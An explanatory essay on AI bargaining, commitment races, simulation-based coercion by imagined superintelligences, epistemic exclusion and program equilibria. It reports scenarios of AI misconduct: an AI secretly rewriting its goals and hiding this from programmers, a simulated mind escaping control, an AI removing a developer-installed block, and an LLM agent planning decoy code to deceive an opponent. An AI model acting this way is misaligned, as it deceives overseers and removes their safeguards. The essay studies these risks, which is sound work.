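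Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed stuck at the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it just as plausible that the best anyone can do is try to win the race to commit first as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, which ruled out some naive proposals.

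Refusing unfair demands discourages opponents who adjust to the refusal. DiGiovanni objects that an opponent can reason in the same way as the refuser: "If I compromise to avoid conflict, I lose bargaining power." It may then adopt its own fixed rule against accepting what others call fair, and decline to revise its beliefs about them for the same reason. When the two meet, the opponent's behaviour looks pointlessly destructive, but it results from a commitment that seemed profitable at the time.

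Soto adds that an opponent could punish an agent more the further its idea of a fair split is from the opponent's own preferred split. An agent that wanted to avoid punishment would then have a reason to change its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky replies that capable agents wouldn't reward attempts to be one step cleverer than they are, so there would be nothing to gain by trying. Soto asks why most superintelligences should share that attitude, since one that believed most others were simulating it and adjusting to it would have a reason to be stubborn.

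Kokotajlo accepted much of DiGiovanni's point but distinguished exploitation from other harm. An agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats, because exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. But it can still suffer badly if it meets many opponents that are already committed to hurting whoever refuses.

He has several reasons to think there will be few such opponents. Aggressive commitments are attractive only to an agent that expects its opponents to be consequentialists. If many opponents have defences against exploitation, aggression wastes resources and may unite the others against the aggressor. Few agents start out as consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way, since evolution and culture have given people such defences, including anger, oaths and norms of fairness. And an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a consequentialist.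 DiGiovanni agreed that such asymmetries should make the most destructive commitments rare, because an agent would need extreme values and little to lose to make one, but he added that nobody knows what a misaligned AI might prefer.

Kokotajlo also points out that kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. He expects AIs to handle these problems at least as well as people do, with some squabbling and the occasional fight before they settle on stable norms.

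Dai was less reassured. People often give in to threats, and an AI that learned how to bargain from people, or deferred to them, might do no better. Human exploiters also face practical limits, since they have to keep their victims alive, working and not too rebellious. A superintelligence could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI with its own goals and hand over control. Kokotajlo conceded that an AI that deferred to people would be about as good at bargaining as they are, and he still treated commitment races as one of his highest priorities.

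By the end of the exchange, nobody was claiming that capable agents would certainly avoid the race to commit, or that they were bound to end up in conflict. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent gains nothing by making unfair demands of agents that visibly follow the rule. But the rule cannot stop an agent that committed before knowing whom it would face, so how often it prevents conflict depends on what early AIs believe about one another, and there is very little evidence about that.

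Another of Kokotajlo's readers doubted that bargaining matters much, arguing that an agent can influence another only as far as it can hurt the other, so negotiating skill adds little for an agent that is already far stronger. Kokotajlo agreed that raw power may often be worth more than bargaining power. But agents of similar strength would still have a reason to race to commit first, and they would do so while less capable than they would later become.

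### Bargaining in two phases

DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining describes how a race to commit could arise step by step. It divides the interaction at a time T, the first moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. A program is a full bargaining procedure that can respond to the other side's program.

Before T, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can credibly commit to limits on the program it will use, or to one particular program.
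- It can open or close information channels, such as a trusted server that shows whether the other agent has made a commitment.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to make commitments.

After T, each program outputs a demand and a fallback plan in case bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. If Alice's program demands 50% and Bob's demands 70%, each carries out its fallback plan, which could mean walking away or fighting.

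An agent might close its own information channel to discourage its rival from committing first. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. In the meantime, Bob could commit to a high demand that her program would reject, but he would want to do this only if he expected her to find out and adjust. She can remove his reason by showing him that she won't check what he has done until her own commitment is ready. Similarly, a driver in Chicken who visibly puts on a blindfold gives the other driver no reason to throw away the steering wheel. But Bob may close his channel too, and both may then commit to incompatible programs without knowing it.

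In a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why agents with such flexible commitments would ever make incompatible demands. He considers three ways in which Bob could try to avoid a clash:

1. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice may have written it to demand more from anyone who looks first, because looking suggests that Bob intends to give way.
2. Bob could choose blindly but have his program lower its demand whenever there is a clash. Alice's program may demand more from programs of that type too.
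3. Bob could rely on Alice reasoning just as he does, so that both choose compatible demands. But even two agents with the same decision theory may have different evidence or think about the problem differently.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and Alice's program leaves $3 for anyone who looks at it before making a demand. If Bob looks, he gets $3 for certain. If he demands $5 without looking, he gets either $5 or nothing, so he expects to do better on average by not looking if he thinks the chance of agreement is above 60%. If failure would also cost him $10, the chance has to be above about 87%. A more destructive conflict gives Bob a stronger reason to look, but he may still be tempted to commit blindly if he is confident enough of agreement.

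DiGiovanni concludes that researchers should not assume that AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium. Agents normally need fairly accurate expectations about each other to reach one, but here each has a reason to stay uncertain about the other until it has committed. He recommends studying what the agents might believe about each other, and why, rather than relying on phrases like "moving first" or "not wanting to be exploited". He does not claim that miscoordination is inevitable.

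The model leaves out some things that could make conflict more or less likely. It assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no part. The model also omits choices by human developers, such as training their AIs to be cooperative.

### Slowing the race down

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could make one cautious commitment early on: to keep learning, but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has studied commitment races in general and adopted a good way of bargaining. This could let it become wiser without adjusting to its opponents' demands in the process.

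This would probably improve the commitments that agents eventually make, but it has some of the same weaknesses as closing an information channel. Others have to be able to tell that the agent isn't thinking about them, or they will still try to influence it. An opponent may also commit to a high demand in the meantime, which the agent's strategy will then have to deal with. As Soto observes, even simple reflection on a game's incentives reveals something about what others will do, so the agent has to judge which subjects are safe before it has explored them.

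Human developers could similarly delay by leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable AIs. DiGiovanni favours this for most of the problem, but thinks some of the work can't wait, because developers might build bad commitments into early AIs and making cooperative commitments credible may take a long time. His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that AIs or people could also lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, changes to bargaining that would make its failure less harmful for everyone.

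Another proposal is to make all commitments pass through a shared system with a mandatory waiting period. The system could be a blockchain or a powerful international body, as long as everyone accepts its record of when each commitment was published. It has three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Until then, the agent can withdraw it.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It submits this in scrambled form, so that nobody can read the decision yet but everyone can check it later. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment.
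3. The decision can depend on what another agent decides, but only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding earlier.

The proposal illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice publishes a commitment to go straight, and Bob does the same one second later, before he has noticed hers. Normally they would crash, but a delay of one minute gives both a chance to withdraw. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw my commitment if Alice keeps hers", and he swerves because she keeps hers.

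Bob has a good reason to submit this decision: whatever Alice has decided, he does at least as well as he would by keeping his commitment unconditionally. If she withdraws, he still goes straight and gains 10. If she doesn't, he loses 20 instead of 100.

The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better outcome. A fourth rule allows an earlier commitment to depend on a later one if both agents agree. Bob could then offer to stop his car, declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she withdraws. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

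The protocol prevents some crashes, but agents would still race to publish first. It also works only if commitments made elsewhere are less credible or more expensive. Its designer thinks the hardest part is getting everyone to adopt it. Agents could try to get around the rules, for instance by announcing a decision openly and paying a reliable intermediary to submit it in scrambled form.

The protocol has a more basic problem when agents can predict each other. If Alice's decision doesn't depend on Bob's, he has no reason to keep his commitment unconditionally. But if she can simulate him, or knows his reputation, she may discover that he goes straight no matter who published first. She would then do better to withdraw, and he would win despite having published second. This can happen because the protocol ranks commitments by publication time, but such agents can commit themselves before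 either has published.

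## Can an AI be threatened by a superintelligence that it only imagines?

An agent can lose its chance to commit first just by thinking about an opponent, and some writers have asked whether the opponent has to be within reach. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might exist in a galaxy too far away ever to send a message. An AI on Earth could still work out that such minds probably exist, predict what they want, and change its behaviour as a result. Nobody has observed anything like this. The debate consists entirely of arguments and thought experiments, and some of the people who developed them doubt that they matter for real systems.

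Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists four things that could go wrong if an AI tried to model alien civilizations:

- It could simulate a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the simulated mind finds a way to escape and take control.
- It could come to believe that it is itself in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation controls everything it sees.
- It could infer a threat and give in to it.
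- It could create conscious beings inside its simulations and harm them, which Arbital calls mindcrime.

Mindcrime wrongs the simulated beings but puts no pressure on the AI. A hostile mind can escape only if the AI runs something close to a working copy of it, but an inferred threat might need only a rough prediction.

### Inferring a threat

Arbital's example of an inferred threat involves a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. The AI on Earth predicts that such a mind would do something terrible unless the AI rewrote its own goals to fill the universe with paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. No message passes between them, so the threat depends on several assumptions:

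- The distant mind cares about paperclips in a place it will never see.
- It can predict whether the AI would give in.
- It can harm something the AI cares about, for instance by simulating the AI or people and making them suffer.
- The AI can predict all this, including what the distant mind would demand.

According to Arbital, the danger disappears to the extent that an agent cannot model such a superintelligence or does not consider logical decision theories, which include updateless and functional decision theory.

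In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly built AI fears that an older superintelligence will destroy it, so it simulates the older mind and bargains with the simulation. The simulated mind threatens to destroy any AI that has not promised to spare the civilization that would one day create it. The younger AI objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage", but then accepts. One reader replied that an AI that already exists has no reason to care about cases in which it doesn't, and that carrying out such a threat could take a ruinous amount of resources. Because the younger AI supplies both sides of the conversation, any mistake in its model of the older mind carries over into the terms it accepts.

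An AI that works out the demand first and then looks for the best reply is in the Countess's position. An updateless policy of refusal would protect it under the same conditions as against any other blackmailer, but the AI cannot find out whether some distant mind harms refusers anyway.

### Copies that the AI cannot tell from itself

The second danger can arise without any threat. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, applies it to an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it perceives. For example, a developer might build an AI to work out who is typing its instructions and do what those people really want. The argument then goes as follows:

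1. A distant superintelligence runs 999 copies of the AI's situation for each real one.
2. The AI works out that these copies probably exist. It cannot tell whether it is one of them.
3. It counts every copy equally, so it puts the probability that it is a copy at 999 in 1,000, or 99.9%.
4. If it is a copy, the distant mind is the real source of the typing. The AI therefore tries to satisfy whatever "programmers" the distant mind has invented.
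5. The real AI reasons in the same way, so the distant mind gains influence over a world it cannot reach.

Each step needs its own assumptions:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The distant mind runs copies | It cares what happens here and can reconstruct the AI's situation closely enough |
| The AI expects the copies | It thinks about distant minds and believes that they reason about AIs like itself |
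| The AI concludes that it is probably a copy | It has no evidence that separates it from the copies, and it counts them equally |
| Its behaviour changes | Its goals depend on what it believes about the causes of its inputs |

The immediate cause of the harm is the AI's own model of the distant mind. The distant mind would do best if the AI expected it to run copies of the AI but it never did. But running copies of an early AI would use very few resources relative to the value of controlling everything that AI might later influence, so a distant mind that could not bluff might really run them.

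The idea began in 2007 as a way to protect people, when Rolf Nelson suggested trying to make a hostile AI suspect that it was in a simulation built to test whether it would spare humanity. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he listed ways this could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered the possibility, or its reasoning might depart from ideal probability theory. Either trait would also make an AI harder for a distant superintelligence to influence. Critics added that, before looking at the world, a hostile AI could make itself unable to understand such threats, although this would not help against a simulator that carried out its threat anyway. Nate Soares argued that decision theory would not save humanity from such an AI, but the proposal still has defenders, including David Matolcsi in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your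 life*.

### Should an AI count every copy equally?

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, defends equal counting with a story about a threat. Dr. Evil is on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. An organization that never lies sends him a message that it has made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. The duplicate is reading the same message. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

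His argument uses a man called Al and a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep whatever the coin does, and both wake up with the same memories. Now suppose that only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, since someone with these memories was going to wake either way, and should still give heads a probability of 10%. Elga infers that in the original case, someone who learned "either heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate" should also say 10%. If *x* is the probability that he is Al, this means

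0.1*x* / (0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*)) = 0.1,

which is true only if *x* is 1/2.

The weak point is the claim that whoever wakes has learned nothing. Someone who thought he was more likely to be Al would take waking up as evidence for heads. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects the indifference principle partly because it confuses risk with uncertainty. On this view, having no idea which person one is differs from knowing that the odds are even.

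Elga was not entirely comfortable with his own conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing in his base hundreds of brains with the same experiences as his own, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. His enemies could then make thousands of brains that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, and he could respond with millions more of his own. Two distant superintelligences with opposite demands could compete to influence an AI's beliefs in the same way.

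Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only copies the agent is sure exist. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that a distant mind runs 999 copies of it, and a 99% chance that nobody runs any. Elga's principle divides only the 1% equally among the original and the copies, so the AI can put its chance of being a copy at just under 1%. A stronger rule would count every observer who might exist, weighted by how likely they are to exist. The AI would then compare an average of 9.99 copies with one original and put its chance of being a copy at about 91%. The argument from a merely imagined superintelligence needs something like this stronger rule, or good evidence that the copies are real.

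A commenter on the Arbital page called equal counting a serious failure of learning. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might keep predicting that the simulator was about to step in. After the hundredth time that nothing happened, it should start to doubt the idea. The reply was that the belief might be correct, because a distant mind might be running a million copies, and in that case a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would fail.

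Wei Dai gave another reason why experience might not help. The simulators could end each simulation soon after intervening in it, then start a new one from the real world's latest history, in which no intervention has happened. The AI would keep seeing an ordinary world, but the number of copies sharing its memories would not fall.

### What refusing threats would and would not block

Refusing threats helps only when the distant mind is relying on a threat:

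| How the distant mind gets its way | Would a policy of refusing threats help? |
|---|---|
| The AI infers a threat against something it values | Yes, if the distant mind predicts the refusal accurately |
| The AI fears punishment because it may be a copy | Yes, on the same condition, but a copy that refuses may suffer if the prediction is wrong |
| The AI expects a reward from the simulators | No, because this is an offer |
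| The AI mistakes the simulators' inventions for its programmers | No, because the AI thinks it is doing its job |
| A simulated mind escapes | No |

Causal decision theory does not avoid the problem either, because an agent that follows it and thinks it is probably a simulated copy has an ordinary causal reason to please whoever runs the simulation.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) shows that the problem can affect even an AI whose only goal is to predict accurately. In its example, humanity asks such an AI, the Oracle, whether humanity's president will be happier in ten years if humanity fights a neighbouring alien civilization or gives in to its demands. On the ordinary evidence, humanity would win and the president would be glad to have fought. But the Oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute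 to run, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It expects the simulators to show it a happy president if it recommends giving in and an unhappy one if it recommends war. So it predicts that the president will be happier if humanity gives in, and the real humanity hands over its territory.

Matolcsi argues that people should have considered how much was at stake instead of asking for a probability. A decision in the real world may affect whole planets, while one in a simulation that takes little computing power affects almost nothing. Suppose the right choice is worth 1,000,000 if the AI is real and 1 if it is a simulated copy. Even if the AI is 99.9% sure it is a copy, the real case adds about 1,000 to the expected value of that choice and the simulated case adds about 1, so the AI should act as if it were real.

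This helps an agent that cares about the total effect of its choices, but it would not reassure Dr. Evil, who is worried about being tortured himself. The simulators could also raise the stakes by promising something valuable in their own universe. Matolcsi would treat such a promise as a fair deal that should influence the agent. But a large enough promise or threat could outweigh everything else, however unlikely it was.

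One of Matolcsi's readers objected that an AI cannot know what imaginary simulators want, so their possible demands give it no reason to prefer any action. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them. The reader also argued that anybody could exploit an agent that took such reasoning seriously by inventing a large enough threat. Companies, the reader added, would train this weakness out of their products long before they built superhuman systems. Matolcsi agreed that ordinary training would not produce his Oracle, and he considers the argument largely irrelevant in the near term.

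### How much the distant mind needs

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, studies an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and favours the shortest. Wyeth used to think that such a predictor would not be fooled by simulators it only imagined. He now takes the danger more seriously because the predictor does not expect to be running on a computer. It would therefore find its own position inside a robot surprising, and a universe whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision-makers could seem to explain it.

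But the argument requires the simulators' universe to have simple laws and to produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have vast computing power to spare, and the AI they hope to influence must be able to reason about them. If there are several such civilizations, they may have to coordinate without being able to fully predict one another. Wyeth guesses that the problem does not arise in practice, partly because nobody can run full Solomonoff induction in our universe and the argument may not apply to approximations.

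In the comments, one reader suggested that the right decision theory could solve the problem, because simulators have no reason to plant beliefs that an agent will not act on. Another answered that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory. A planted belief would look to the agent like any other fact about the world.

### An AI that does not think about such minds

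Arbital proposes building the first advanced AIs so that they do not think about aliens at all. No known task requires an AI to model distant superintelligences, unless its developers intend it to run the world on its own authority. Arbital also suggests alarms that go off when an AI starts to imagine distant minds planning to manipulate it. Finally, it recommends avoiding designs in which a mistaken belief about the AI's surroundings would be enough to cause a catastrophe and no check relies on a signal the developers can send directly.

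Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes the more general idea of an AI that does not model some part of reality and does not want to. He wrote that nobody had investigated how to make this last once the AI could reflect on its own design. This is hard because most facts are connected to many others. An AI that had to predict everything except the contents of someone's basement might build something that served as a model of the basement under another name. A mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime would have trouble multiplying 3 by 111. An AI that wondered why astronomers see no sign of aliens would soon come close to the forbidden subject. Yudkowsky thought that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice.

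Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Arbital credits with noticing the problem of simulated environments, doubted that a simulated hostile mind was worth worrying about. In the comments on Arbital's page, he argued that it would be a problem only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens had become the best way to build a powerful AI. He expected an AI with that much computing power to also be thinking about how to think. Developers would then need it to judge its own robustness correctly, which he thought they had to achieve anyway. He added that concerns that sound crazy need stronger support than this one has, because raising weak ones makes it harder to get people to listen to the real ones.

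Yudkowsky replied that he meant an AI with enormous abilities whose goals make it use only a fraction of them. If it simulated a smaller, hostile mind that had no such limits, that mind could be more dangerous than the AI itself. He agreed that he would not start with this problem when talking to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously. His reply gives a reason to keep this kind of AI from simulating such minds, but it does not show that the AI would be likely to simulate them.

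In another comment, on the companion page, someone questioned the safeguard itself, writing that it seems futile to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering these scenarios if people can imagine them. The scenarios also appear in the kind of public writing that developers use to train language models.

### Would the AI remove the block?

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI would have a reason to undo the safeguard. In its example, developers have built a superintelligence for a single task, such as putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The AI cares about people and wants to leave them unharmed. The AI reads *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers try to find out whether a mysterious correspondent is human or is sending messages from beyond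 the Earth.

The AI realizes that it is in a similar position, since it cannot assume that the people instructing it are who they appear to be. When it tries to check, it notices that it cannot think properly about distant superintelligences. Its developers may have installed this block to protect it, but a distant superintelligence posing as humanity would also want the block, to avoid discovery. Because the AI cares about the real humanity, it feels obliged to remove the block and find out who is instructing it. It then has only its own judgment to protect it when it thinks about distant superintelligences, and the developers' work on the block has achieved nothing.

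This story requires a partial block, because a complete one would stop the AI from thinking about aliens and what they might want, so it couldn't suspect them of installing the block. But Yudkowsky's basement example suggests that a complete block may be impossible to build. The developers could explain the partial block to the AI in advance, but an AI that doubted who they were would also have reason to doubt the explanation.

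The post recommends making the AI's reasoning robust enough to consider distant minds without being manipulated by them, but acknowledges that it offers no method for doing this and describes only one scenario. Keeping a limited AI from thinking about distant minds may be easier than securing its reasoning against every argument it could ever think of, because the restriction has to hold only until the AI finishes its task. The post argues, however, that even a limited superintelligence would almost inevitably come to think about distant minds. If so, developers would need the robust reasoning anyway, and the restriction could at most delay when the AI has to rely on it.

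## Does it help if the agents can read each other's code?

Two AI agents that meet in ordinary business could exchange their source code before they act, whereas an AI reasoning about a distant superintelligence has to guess what it would do. Game theorists model this exchange with program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input and then chooses an action. Several researchers proposed the idea independently from 1984 onwards. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player could gain by replacing only their own.

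### Cooperating with a copy

Caspar Oesterheld gives a simple version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in an interview with Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP. Each of two players can either keep $1 or give the other player $3:

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | $3, $3 | $0, $4 |
| **Keep** | $4, $0 | $1, $1 |

As in any Prisoner's Dilemma, two self-interested players both defect, which here means that they keep and get $1 each.

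Now suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, give. Otherwise, keep." The programs match, so both players get $3. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that keeps, and would get at most $1. Cooperation is therefore stable, but so is the old outcome, because if both players submit programs that always keep, neither gains by switching alone.

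The programs' text has to match exactly. Both programs will keep if one has an extra space or states the same rule in a different order ("If the programs differ, keep. Otherwise, give"). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria extremely fragile because people from different communities could easily write slightly different versions.

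### Proving that the other program will cooperate

In 2013, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worked out a less fragile method, which their co-author LaVictoire announced in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program tries to prove that the other program will give. If it succeeds, it gives; otherwise it keeps. Extra spaces in the code no longer matter, because they don't change what the program does.

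Two such programs might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they are not:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs give.
2. If P had a proof, each program would find it and give, so P would be true.
3. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove step 2.
4. According to Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
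5. So P has a proof, both programs find it, and both give.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works if each program checks only those up to some length. The programs' limits can differ, as long as both are high enough.

The argument would work just as well for a bad outcome. Suppose each program looked for a proof that the other would keep, and kept if it found one but gave otherwise. Then both would keep. The programmer has to decide which outcome the program should try to prove.

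Cooper and colleagues say that if the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs that agents hold about each other, but it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

### Running the other program

Simulation avoids the need for proofs. A program could run its opponent, see what it does and copy it. But two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this by adding a small chance of cooperating outright. With a chance of 10%, the program works as follows:

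1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below 0.1, give.
3. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and do whatever it does.

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. Alice's program draws 0.62, so it simulates Bob's. This first simulation draws 0.35, so it simulates Alice's program. The second simulation draws 0.07 and gives. The first simulation copies the second, and Alice's real program copies the first. Every chain ends with a program that gives, so both players always give. A chain contains nine simulations on average.

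If Bob instead submits a program that gives with probability q, Alice's program gives with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. Bob expects to keep 1 − q dollars and receive 3(0.1 + 0.9q), for a total of 1.30 + 1.70q. He averages $1.30 if his program never gives, $2.15 if it gives half the time and $3 if it always gives, so he does best by cooperating. Oesterheld compares Alice's program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

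This method treats two programs alike if they behave alike, and it works on programs that nobody can interpret. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that its weakness is how much computing time it takes. With a 1% chance of cooperating outright, the average chain would contain 99 simulations.

The simple version fails with three players. If each program simulates both others 90% of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process finishes only about one time in nine. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program first draw the number of rounds it will simulate. Each program then controls the random numbers its simulated programs receive, so that they simulate fewer rounds. Storing results instead of recomputing them keeps the expected running time finite.

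Cooper and colleagues' programs work best if all players can see the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, some cooperation becomes impossible. In one game, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, but a pirate who defects can run off with 14. The best punishment for defecting requires both other pirates to hire a lawyer at the same time. If a pirate defects at random, the other two use different random draws when they simulate him, so often only one of them hires a lawyer. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely only on simulation cannot make full cooperation stable in this game.

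### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if everyone else were trying to hurt them. These outcomes include cooperative ones, but also many unfair ones.

In Oesterheld's example, one player gives 100% of the time and averages $1.80, while the other gives only 60% of the time and averages $3.40. The first player accepts this because the second's program always keeps if the first submits any other program, which would leave the first with at most $1.

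Chicken has a similar range of outcomes. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver can always secure −1 by swerving. Each of these pairs of programs is an equilibrium:

| Alice's program | Bob's program | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve if Bob's program is identical, otherwise go straight | The same | 0 | 0 |
| Always go straight | Always swerve | 1 | −1 |
| Always swerve | Always go straight | −1 | 1 |
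| Go straight 30% of the time if Bob's program is identical, otherwise always go straight | The same | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the last pair, the drivers crash in 9% of their meetings, and both would prefer the first pair. But neither can do better alone, because a driver who changes programs will face a program that goes straight. Likewise, when Alice and Bob have to make compatible demands on $10, any split can be an equilibrium if each program demands the full $10 when it faces a program it doesn't recognize.

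Readable code can also make extortion possible where it would otherwise fail. If Alice and Bob simply choose their actions, her threat to run the advertisements isn't credible and he stays in the market. But if she can submit a program that runs them unless Bob's program leaves, his best reply is a program that leaves, because her code makes the threat credible without a bet, a witness or a reputation.

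In another equilibrium, Bob's program always stays and Alice's never advertises. Which of the two equilibria they reach depends on what each expects the other to submit, so the race to commit first becomes a race to choose a program. Simulation doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach either, since Cooper and colleagues' programs can support almost the same range of outcomes when they share random numbers.

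Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, argue that having agents reveal their code or commitment strategies may be impractical and could lead to incompatible commitments. They instead have each agent propose only its current action. The agents then decide whether to commit to the combined plan, which binds them only if all agree. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also leaves less room for threats, because agents propose actions rather than rules for punishing each other.

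### Contests between programs

A 2013 contest on the forum LessWrong, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, tried program games in practice. Its rules include a sample entry that runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in that run. The top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

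Filan took part in a later contest with short JavaScript programs. Many entries searched the opponent's code for text that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you", but a program could contain this text and still defect. These contests show how hard it was for people to write programs that analyse other programs. Language models have since made this much easier.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when strategy names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Current models are far stronger, but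 predicting a program's moves against one simple opponent is much easier than predicting how two programs will respond to each other's code.

In the next experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and the agents could rewrite their programs after each one. Some agents were instructed only to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins that reduce the other player's score.

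The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted, by studying the previous match and rewriting their own programs. Another model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit for tat, which don't need to read code.

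Agents told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents, but one of them shows how readable code can mislead. Playing the Coin Game, it planned to write a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program did predict the opponent's moves, but it left out the decoy and the comment.

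Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a separate test, pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs, with instructions to cooperate with similar code. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating with similar code is much less fragile than requiring an exact match. But the instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs may have cooperated because of past moves rather than similar code.

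These experiments provide little evidence about threats. Both games lasted many rounds, which can make cooperation stable even when the agents can't read each other's code. Neither game required them to divide something or risk a disastrous clash.

### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short written descriptions of strategies. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the recipient, who has no say, or keeps them all. Before deciding, the dictator can read the strategy the recipient would use as dictator. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient's and outputs the decision.

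Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so receiving half is worth about five times what sharing costs the dictator. Nine strategies met each other and themselves in both roles. These were the top three and the bottom two:

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share with those who would share with you | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, unless they share with everyone | 59.0 |
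| **Chivalry** | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

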